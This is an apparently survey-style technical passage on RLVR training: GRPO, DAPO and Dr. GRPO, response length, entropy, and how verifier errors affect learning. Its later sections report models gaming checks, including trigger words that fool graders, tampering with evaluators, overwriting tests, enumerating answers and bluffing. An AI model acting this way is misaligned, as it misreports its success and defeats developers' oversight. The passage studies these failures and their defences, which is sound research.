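For mathematics, the program usually compares the model's final answer with an answer key. The model is prompted to put that answer in a fixed place, such as a box. The program has to accept equivalent forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5. *DAPO* (2025), a report on an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, avoids most of this difficulty by using a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer is a whole number. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the answer to the rewritten problem was a + b + c.

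For code, the checking program runs unit tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek that later appeared in *Nature*, describes how the company built tests for 7,655 contest problems whose official tests were not public. A model wrote programs to generate test inputs. DeepSeek then used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and kept the tests that caught flaws in incorrect submissions.

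A program can also check whether a response follows an instruction about its form, such as a word limit. Tülu 3 uses a checking function for each type of constraint. DeepSeek rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between two markers and gave this format reward the same weight as the reward for a correct answer. DeepSeek left proofs out of its mathematics data because their correctness is hard to determine, although a program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

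### GRPO

Tülu 3 used PPO, but most open reasoning models now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. PPO trains a value network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the final reward from a partial response. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that this is difficult when responses are long, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written.

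GRPO has no value network. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

A_i is the advantage of response i and applies to every token in it. If two responses in a group of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct response has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each incorrect one has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

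The policy then maximises

(1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t [ min(ρA_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A_i) − β KL ]

where |y_i| is the number of tokens in response i, and ρ is a token's probability under the policy divided by its probability when the response was sampled. The clipping comes from PPO. The KL penalty is part of the loss here, whereas PPO subtracts it from the reward.

GRPO can use a learned reward model instead of a programmatic check. In the original experiments, a learned reward model scored 64 responses to each question. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. GRPO's main advantage over PPO may be convenience. When DeepSeek compared them on MATH, PPO did much worse than GRPO with a common default setting but came close after tuning.

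### Tülu 3 and R1-Zero

Tülu 3's developers applied RLVR to models that had already been through SFT and DPO. They used about 30,000 prompts from GSM8K, MATH and a set of instructions with checkable constraints. These are the scores before and after RLVR:

| Test | 8B, before | 8B, after | 70B, before | 70B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
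| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Safety | 87.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Average of 12 tests | 64.4 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The gains were modest and mostly limited to the skills that the checks covered. Adding a reward model's score to the check made results noisier, and the check alone did better on GSM8K. The final runs still used a reward model to initialize PPO's value network.

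DeepSeek used RLVR on a much larger scale. It trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without any earlier fine-tuning. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question. That makes about 5.3 million responses, compared with 256,000 for InstructGPT.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a US school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. The responses grew much longer during training, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches. Its responses also mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, so DeepSeek added other training stages to produce R1.

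DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of computing and complicated the pipeline. For R1's general conversation data, where no program could check the answers, DeepSeek did use reward models, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. It found that longer training against them could lead to reward hacking.

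### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight responses are correct or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Software adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero. Such a group still takes as much compute to generate as any other.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out how much each group contributes. If k of G responses are correct, the update before any clipping or KL penalty is

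σ × (average gradient of the correct responses − average gradient of the incorrect ones)

where σ = √(k(G − k))/G, which is the standard deviation of the rewards. An evenly split group therefore has the most weight. Dr. GRPO, a variant described below, skips the division by the standard deviation, which changes the weight to σ²:

| Correct out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect | Weight in GRPO | Weight in Dr. GRPO |
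|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts gives no signal with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem that it solves 5% of the time, the probability is 66% with groups of eight. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal, and with groups of 64, 17% still would not.

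DAPO's dynamic sampling discards groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. The discarded groups would have contributed no gradient, but replacing them keeps the number of useful prompts in each batch constant and makes the updates less noisy. Although this takes more samples, training reached the same accuracy sooner in *DAPO*'s experiments. This is partly because the longest responses in a batch determine how long generation takes, so extra samples need not add much time.

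Unanimous groups are also a problem if the reward has a second component. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, but two earn a bonus of 0.01 for being short. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus, so those two wrong answers get an advantage of +1.73, the same as if they had been the only correct ones. *EFRame* (2025) warns that such cases can lead to reward hacking and recommends using only pass-or-fail rewards where possible.

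### Why responses grow longer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that some of the growth in response length occurs because GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length. In the group with two correct responses, a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets a penalty of 0.0058 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens gets 0.00058. Training therefore discourages short wrong answers more strongly than long ones. Among correct answers, it favours short ones.

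Liu and colleagues' variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), divides by a constant instead of the response length and drops the division by the standard deviation. They tested it on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. With ordinary GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy. Responses still lengthened at first under both methods, so the bias explains only part of the growth. Liu and colleagues also found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined.

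*RL in Name Only?* (2025) also links the growth to wrong answers. A simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect responses than when it used only correct ones. The harm from the bias depends on the starting model. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), averaging over each response made training unstable for a Qwen3 base model, whose answers to the same prompt varied widely in length. Training was stable for a model that had already learned to write long reasoning.

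Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to very easy and very hard questions, which Liu and colleagues call a "difficulty bias". Removing the division is not clearly an improvement. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of problems to 99%, while Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, reached 88% in the same number of steps. But each simulated problem had its own parameter, so learning on one could not help with another, whereas in a language model it can.

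### Loss of diversity

As training makes successful responses more likely, the policy may stop producing alternatives. Researchers track this with entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The DAPO paper reports that entropy fell quickly in early runs with PPO and GRPO, until some groups contained nearly identical responses.

DAPO traced part of the problem to clipping. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. A token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which it can never reach because probabilities can't exceed 1, so clipping restrains rare tokens much more than common ones. DAPO's "clip-higher" raises the upper limit to 1.28 times the old probability and leaves the lower limit unchanged. Over ten rounds, a token could then become about 12 times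 as likely, compared with 6 times before. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage. It reported that lower values cut off the gradient for many tokens, while higher ones could make training unstable.

The DAPO team added their changes one at a time to GRPO, starting from the Qwen2.5-32B base model:

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36% |
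| + clip-higher | 38% |
| + gradual penalty near the length limit | 41% |
| + same weight for every token, whatever the response length | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% |

DeepSeek's R1-Zero run on the same base model reached 47%, with twice as many training steps. The first change helped because a response cut off at the length limit may contain sound reasoning, and penalising it as wrong adds noise. Since each version includes the earlier changes, the order in which they were added may affect how much each one seems to contribute. The 20-point difference is still larger than most differences between preference losses in the earlier comparisons, and all of it comes from details of the algorithm and the handling of long responses.

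### Whether to keep the KL penalty

Liu and colleagues argue that a rule-based check, unlike a reward model, does not become less accurate as the policy drifts, so developers can drop the KL penalty and save the memory the reference model uses. The DAPO team dropped the penalty because a model that learns long reasoning has to move far from its starting point. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) also leave it out, to encourage exploration.

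DeepSeek kept a weak KL penalty for R1-Zero, with β at 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Because the reference model is updated, the penalty limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually move from the starting model.

In Tülu 3's experiments, weakening the penalty let the policy drift further and usually lowered its average score across all the tests. A program that applies the same rule to every mathematics answer still does not measure whether the model is getting worse at something else. That may not matter for a model meant only for mathematics, but for a general assistant it is a good reason to keep the penalty or stop training early. Tülu 3's developers also chose earlier checkpoints over the last ones.

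Training on several kinds of task does not fully solve this. Lambert and Timbers (2026) report in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* that mixing mathematics, code and agent tasks in one run eventually improves some abilities at the expense of others.

### What data RLVR needs

RLVR needs prompts with checkable answers, but no preference pairs or example solutions. The datasets can be fairly small. The DAPO team used 17,000 mathematics problems. For R1, DeepSeek used 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic puzzles and 8,000 bugs to fix in real software.

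The starting model must also succeed sometimes. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight attempts will contain no correct answer, and so will 53% of groups of 64. If it never succeeds, training has no correct answers to reinforce. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest testing a base model by giving it eight attempts at each problem. All the models they tested, from 1.5 to 685 billion parameters, could solve some of the problems.

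A model that occasionally succeeds does not always gain much from RLVR. It barely improved Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics, but it worked much better after Liu and colleagues pretrained the model on more mathematical text. The prompt format matters too. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests when it received only the question, and 0.0% with the instructions DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

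### Does RLVR add new abilities?

DeepSeek describes R1-Zero's checking and backtracking as behaviour that emerged from reinforcement learning. Another view is that the base model can already do these things, and training only makes them more frequent. DeepSeekMath contained early evidence for this view. Reinforcement learning improved the model's accuracy under majority voting over many attempts, but it did not increase the share of problems with at least one correct attempt.

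That share is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to compare base models with their RLVR-trained versions. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

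Training can raise a model's average accuracy on one attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. In a hypothetical example, a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B, so its average accuracy on one attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But with 128 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

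Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems on which its accuracy was below 5%, and 24 of them had at least one solution with valid reasoning. On AIME, five of the six problems they checked did. They found the same pattern in code, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. The base model also gave a reasonably high probability to the trained model's solutions.

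These results are strong evidence that the RLVR runs studied mostly made existing solutions more frequent. But a user who asks once benefits from the higher accuracy, and 128 attempts help only if there is a way to identify the correct one. The narrowing might also come from the loss of diversity that clip-higher is meant to prevent. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses clip-higher and dynamic sampling for this reason in much longer training runs. Those two changes don't fully solve the problem, since the DAPO team's own 32-billion-parameter model was also overtaken by its base model.

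Liu and colleagues questioned the reported gains on other grounds. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model behind R1-Zero, already wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" and rechecked its work before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did so more often, but its responses that included rechecking were not necessarily more accurate. The size of some gains also depends on the prompt used to test the base model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 7.9% with DeepSeek's instructions and 33.1% with only the question. RLVR brought it to about 40% either way, a gain of about 32 points with the instructions and 7 without them.

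*Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported that Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially at mathematics even when the rewards were random, while Llama and OLMo models mostly did not. If a random reward can bring out an ability, the model must already have had it. A gain on Qwen alone is therefore weak evidence that a new training method works.

Reinforcement learning can tolerate some incorrect rewards, but this does not make correct rewards unnecessary. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review an experiment that reversed the rewards for a share of the questions. With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. With 50% reversed, which leaves no information in the reward, the model did not learn. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed.

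Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, and they tested open models of up to 32 billion parameters. They suggest that longer training, better exploration and tasks with many steps of interaction could achieve more. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of tasks can extend a model's reasoning ability beyond that of its base model.

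Training on easier problems first could help a model learn harder ones. Suppose a solution needs three steps, and the base model gets each one right 1% of the time. It will find the whole solution about once in a million attempts. Even a thousand attempts would have only about a 0.1% chance of including a correct solution, so RLVR on that problem alone would almost never produce a reward. If training on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 50%, the model will solve the full problem one time in eight.

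## What happens when a check is wrong

A program used as a verifier can accept a wrong response, which is a false positive, or reject a right one, which is a false negative. DeepSeek preferred such programs to reward models because policies learn to exploit reward models, and Srivastava and Aggarwal's survey argues that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors, covering checks of answers, code and formal proofs. They found that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can learn to trigger its errors.

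### How often programs err, and in which direction

Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting right answers. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but they accept only 86% to 93% of right answers. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of right answers. One audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were right. Most of these differed from the key only in language, formatting or notation.

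Checkers tend to reject right answers more often than they accept wrong ones, because a right answer can take many forms, all of which the programmers have to anticipate, while a wrong answer rarely matches the key by accident. The rejection rate depends heavily on the settings. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. Checkers also accept some wrong answers, and one accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

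When unit tests err, they usually accept a wrong program rather than reject a right one. A right program passes however it is written, but because the tests cover a limited set of inputs, a wrong program also passes if it fails only on inputs they leave out. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80 times as many tests, models' measured success fell by up to 29%. On MBPP, a similar set, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer set of tests rejected, though inspection showed that only about half of these were wrong.

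Deliberately searching for gaps in the tests reveals more of them. For 28.5% of the bug-fixing tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, an automated attacker found a fix that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests. Adding tests does not always solve the problem. When language models wrote tests to close such gaps, 62% of these tests were defective and rejected the correct fix.

Formal proofs come closest to an ideal check. The core of Lean, a widely used proof checker, verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it cannot verify that the statement matches the intended problem. For example, any theorem about a number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3 can be proved, whatever its conclusion, because no such number exists. An audit of five Lean benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, including such empty statements and statements that no one could prove. When a system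 translated ordinary answers into formal statements and then proved them, about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

### How much of the signal random errors remove

Suppose a verifier errs at random, with a false-positive rate FP and a false-negative rate FN that are the same for every response. A right response then earns an average reward of 1 − FN, and a wrong one earns FP. The difference between them is

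J = 1 − FP − FN

GRPO updates the policy using only the difference between each response's reward and its group's average. With a false-positive rate of 0.05 and a false-negative rate of 0.20, correct responses earn 0.80 on average and wrong ones 0.05, so J, the difference between them, is 0.75. If half the group is correct, the group's average reward is 0.425. Correct responses then average 0.375 above it and wrong ones 0.375 below it, which is three quarters of the 0.5 they would differ from the average under a perfect check.

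GRPO changes the factor because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. For a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, the same errors raise that standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.28, and the signal falls to 58% of its full strength. More than half of the accepted responses are wrong, because wrong responses are so much more common than right ones. Training still moves in the right direction, because a right response is 16 times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one.

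Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies over a whole run. If p is the probability of a wrong response, then in their simplified model of GRPO it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, as long as the policy is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the sign of J decides the outcome. When J is positive, wrong responses die out, however slowly. When it is zero, the policy drifts, and when it is negative, wrong responses take over. Training runs on Python problems with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model changed direction at J = 0, as the formula predicts.

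Reversing the reward for a share s of the questions makes J equal to 1 − 2s, the same factor by which random errors in preference labels scale DPO's gradient. In the earlier results, Qwen2.5-7B learned at J = 0.2 but not at J = 0, as the formula predicts. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at J = 0.4, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

Slower learning also means lower accuracy when training has to stop. In Rad and colleagues' experiments, training with clean rewards led to 20.8% accuracy. At J = 0.3, accuracy was 16.0% when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. A KL penalty can make this loss of accuracy permanent. Errors in the checks weaken the push from the reward but not the penalty's pull towards the reference model, so the two balance at a lower accuracy and further training does not help.

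### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

The formula for J treats the error rates as fixed. Real verifiers usually err on particular kinds of response, and the policy can learn to write more or fewer of those responses. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding errors to an exact check. The models had to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With the exact check, training raised their accuracy from about 20% to about 90%.

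| Added error | What happened |
|---|---|
| random errors, at rates of 20% or 50% | slower learning, similar final accuracy in most runs |
| rejects right answers in a common mathematical format | slower learning, until the model stopped using the format |
| rejects right answers written in English | a longer delay, until the model found a way round the language test |
| accepts answers close enough to the right number | accuracy levelled off too early |
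| accepts any response containing "Certainly" | accuracy levelled off too early |
| accepts any response containing "python" | accuracy fell almost to zero |

By Gupta and Joshi's account, the "Certainly" run ended at 64.3% accuracy and the "python" run at 0.6%, against 85.6% with the exact check.

A policy can find a way around false negatives and still learn the task. When the verifier rejected English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept writing in English but repeated words until the language detector misclassified its text. In both cases, correct answers earned rewards again. False positives can stop the policy from learning the task. If the verifier accepts any response that begins with "Certainly", the gradient vanishes once the model begins every response that way, because every response passes.

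That explains why accuracy stops rising, but not why "python" made it fall. Egashira and colleagues found that the models wrote what looked like Python code and invented its output, since they couldn't run it, rather than just inserting the word into their usual working. Training favoured these invented outputs over ordinary step-by-step arithmetic because a response containing "python" always passes the check, while the arithmetic sometimes fails.

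To predict which triggers do this, Egashira and colleagues averaged the true advantage of all responses containing a trigger, meaning the advantage they would have under the exact check. Suppose half of all responses are right, so a right one has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. If 60% of the responses with "Certainly" are right, their average advantage is +0.2. If 10% of the responses with Python code are right, their average is −0.8.

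The experiment was repeated with many three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a negative average led to collapse, and common phrases with a positive average made accuracy level off. Rare phrases with a negative average mostly disappeared before causing harm, because the wrong answers that came with them also became rarer.

The error rate at the start of training was a poor guide to how much damage a faulty check would do. One version of the check accepted answers within a certain distance of the right number on either side. Another accepted them on only one side, which halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, yet it did more damage, probably because it taught the models to guess consistently too high or too low. Similarly, if a trigger that makes the check accept wrong answers is rare before training, the false-positive rate can be near zero and J near 1. If the policy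 later puts the trigger in nearly every response, J falls to nearly zero.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out that RLVR has been described both as tolerating false positives and as amplifying them. Separating the two kinds of error resolves much of this conflict. In one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, MBPP's incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. The wrong programs that passed didn't become more common over 800 steps, apparently because there was no simple pattern for the policy to learn.

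Results are far worse when the policy can rewrite the check. In one such experiment, Phi-4-mini ended up tampering with the evaluator in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. Models differ in how readily they learn to tamper. In a study of eight models that could overwrite their tests, two learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. When researchers first fine-tuned six models on example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating, two of the models began to cheat within 100 steps and their true performance collapsed.

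### Listing answers instead of finding the rule

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors deliberately, whereas Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a loophole that a benchmark's designers could easily have left by accident. Each puzzle describes several trains and labels each one eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Many rules can be right, so the obvious check is to apply the model's rule to the trains and see whether it gives the correct directions.

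An answer that just lists the eastbound trains also passes that check. If train 0 goes east and train 1 goes west, "train 0 is eastbound" gives the right result for both without explaining why. To catch such answers, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and applied the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list that mentions train 0 fails because no train has that name anymore.

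They gave 1,000 puzzles to 16 model configurations. The table shows some of the results on the 250 hardest:

| Model | Trained with RLVR | Real rules found | Lists that passed the ordinary check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | presumably | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | presumably | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | presumably | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | presumably | 3% | 184 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | yes | 2% | 7 |
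| Olmo 3 32B | yes | 2% | 0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | no | 7% | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | presumably not | 2% | 0 |

None of the models without RLVR passed the check by giving a list. GPT-5 nano did so on 74% of the hardest puzzles, and GPT-5 mini did so more often when it had more time to reason. Some lists were worded to look like rules, such as "a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1".

This comparison cannot show that RLVR was the cause. OpenAI has not published how it trained these models, and they differ in many other ways. Two Olmo 3 models were also trained with RLVR but produced no lists. The 3.1 version, which was trained the same way for longer, produced 13 over the whole set.

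Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, changing only the check. With the ordinary check, the reward and the score under renaming rose together for about 250 steps. The reward then kept climbing while the score under renaming levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. When the check included renaming, no gap appeared. This is only one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle, but it is strong evidence that training with the weaker check caused the model to cheat.

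### Why the training record cannot reveal the problem

Helff and colleagues could see the gap because they had a second, stricter check. A developer with only the original check sees just the rising reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives the conditions under which accuracy falls as reward rises, and proves that a developer cannot tell from the training record whether this is happening.

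Suppose the verifier accepts every right response and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of responses it accepts and q the share of those that are wrong, so that the share of right responses is p(1 − q). Accuracy falls while the reward rises whenever

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

For example, if the verifier accepts 50% of responses and a fifth of those are wrong, 40% of all responses are accepted and right. If acceptance then rises to 60% but two fifths of the accepted responses are wrong, only 36% are accepted and right.

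Training can make accepted errors more common in two ways. First, accepted errors contribute to the gradient in proportion to how common they are, so training reinforces them more as they spread. Second, an update that separates accepted responses from rejected ones may help the errors more than the right answers. Learning to write code that runs, for instance, could help a program that passes the tests without solving the problem more than it helps a correct one. The second effect can also favour right answers. In a small simulation, accuracy improved when 10% of the accepted responses were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell throughout when half were wrong.

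Training records alone can't show whether a verifier has accepted wrong answers. Two cases can have the same prompts, verifier, starting model and verdicts, even if every accepted response is right in one and some are wrong in the other. Training depends only on the verdicts, so it produces the same responses, rewards and gradients in both cases. An alarm that relies only on these records must therefore go off equally often in both. For the same reason, no adjustment based on the records alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing right answers. This limit also applies to a KL penalty, which uses only the policy and the verdicts.

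A person reading the responses might still spot the errors by using knowledge of the task that the verdicts do not contain. Moya and colleagues call such a judgement an audit. Their method audits some of the accepted responses and adds a term to the update that makes the audited errors less likely. They remove the part of this correction that points along the reward gradient to avoid slowing the rise in acceptance. To first order, any probability taken from accepted errors then goes to correct responses.

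One experiment tested a correction that relies on auditing responses the verifier accepted. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the last two digits correct and errors earlier, so copying it earned the full reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO without the correction, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% were right. With the correction, 97.2% were right when every accepted response was audited, and 95.2% when a quarter were.

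Auditing was easy in this task because there was one obvious way to cheat on the prompts, and a few audits were enough to expose it. A policy that exploits many unrelated gaps would probably need more audits. The guarantee also assumes that the audits are accurate and together cover the policy's errors.

Occasionally switching to an exact check can also work. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using one on one step in ten rescued most of the runs that would otherwise have levelled off. Preventing the collapse required an exact check on every second step. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger but learned to give correct answers alongside it.

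### Testing and repairing a check

Finding gaps in a verifier before training takes less work than correcting the policy afterwards. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, or feeding it many odd inputs to see which ones it wrongly accepts. This can reveal problems such as a code check that accepts printed text as proof that a program works.

Other studies in Gupta and Joshi's review fixed the weaknesses they found. One sampled 16 programs per task to predict where weak tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false positives. Another study tightened the graders for tool-use tasks, and cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8% with no loss of real successes.

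False negatives, where the checker rejects a correct answer, need a different fix. One method uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck every response the answer checker rejects. This improved accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer, but no one reported how often the small model accepted wrong answers.

If the errors are random and their rates are known, replacing each reward r with (r − FP)/J corrects for them, giving right responses an average of 1 and wrong ones an average of 0. In the example above, a pass would count as 1.27 and a fail as −0.07. A smaller J makes these values larger in magnitude and training noisier. The formula does not correct errors that the policy learns to trigger, because their rates change during training.

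A response can pass a check on instructions, such as a word limit, and still ignore the request. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that earlier work solved this by adding a preference reward model or a judge model. Both use extra memory and computing time, and a preference reward model brings back the component that RLVR had removed.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that no single remedy has yet worked against all three types of error (random, systematic and exploitable). Only seven of the studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

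### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Even a perfect check of the final answer doesn't check the reasoning. In most tasks it is hard to measure how much this matters, because nobody has an exact standard for good reasoning. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that has one. Access rules determine whether a request is allowed or blocked, based on ten features such as the user's role and the tool involved. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features determine each decision. The model states the decision and names the features that determine it.

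Arunkumar and colleagues first tested the checks on prepared explanations, before any training. A check that looked only at the decision picked the worse of two explanations 50.4% of the time, no better than a coin toss. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each check and scored its explanations with the exact standard:

| Check used in training | Quality before | Quality after |
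|---|---|---|
| exact check of the reasons | 0.731 | 0.871 |
| decision only | 0.731 | 0.714 |
| whether the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.731 | 0.667 |

With the decision-only check, the model almost always made the right decision from the start, so 137 of the 150 steps provided no training signal. The third check looked at the reasons but did not penalize naming too many. The model learned to name as many as eight features when three were enough to decide, and its reward reached 0.940 while its explanations got worse. Checking the reasoning incompletely was therefore more harmful here than not checking it at all. Further runs with other models and settings confirmed that this check does harm, but the amount varied widely.

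### When bluffing pays

A check can also fail because it can confirm one answer but not another. Suppose a model has to say whether a program is correct. A test can confirm the answer "buggy" if the model supplies an input on which the program fails, but no number of tests can fully confirm the answer "correct". Training that relies on tests will therefore reward the answer "correct" whenever the tests miss a bug.

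Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked when this teaches a model to bluff. Say that "correct" always earns b, a confirmed bug earns r, and the model's attempts to demonstrate a bug succeed with probability p. On a buggy program, looking for the bug is the better choice only if

p × r > b

One model succeeded in 73.5% of its attempts. If a bluff and a confirmed bug both get a reward of 1, an honest attempt averages only 0.735, so training favours the bluff. To reverse this, the reward for a confirmed bug has to be more than about 1.36 times the reward for a bluff.

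In tests on two code models, on logic puzzles and on school mathematics, no run that satisfied the rule at the start ended in constant bluffing. A few runs slightly below the threshold also stayed honest, because the model got better at proving its claims before bluffing became dominant. When the reward for honest attempts was instead given at random, with the same average, every run below the threshold collapsed into bluffing, because the model had no incentive to improve its attempts.

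Greatly increasing the reward for honest attempts is not a safe solution. When p × r was three times b, the two code models labeled only 45% and 52% of the correct programs as correct. Starting with a large reward and reducing it once the model had become more skilled worked better. On the harder logic puzzles, this kept the model at least 67% honest at a reward level that had reduced honesty to between 4% and 15% when used from the start.

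On the easier puzzles, the model still represented the right answer internally when it bluffed. Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal state before training, and the classifier could still recover the right answer after the model had stopped giving it.

The same rule applies to admitting ignorance. An ordinary correctness check gives no reward for "I don't know", so the model does better by guessing whenever a guess has any chance of being right. If the reward for "I don't know" is too high, the model learns to give up on questions it could have answered. The model in the mathematics experiment answered 70% of the problems correctly at the start, so by this rule the reward for "I don't know" has to be less than 70% of the reward for a right answer.

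### Whether reward hacking spreads

A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks might also behave worse elsewhere. *Wrong the Same Way* cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that reward hacking learned in production training generalised into broader misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions well beyond the original tasks.

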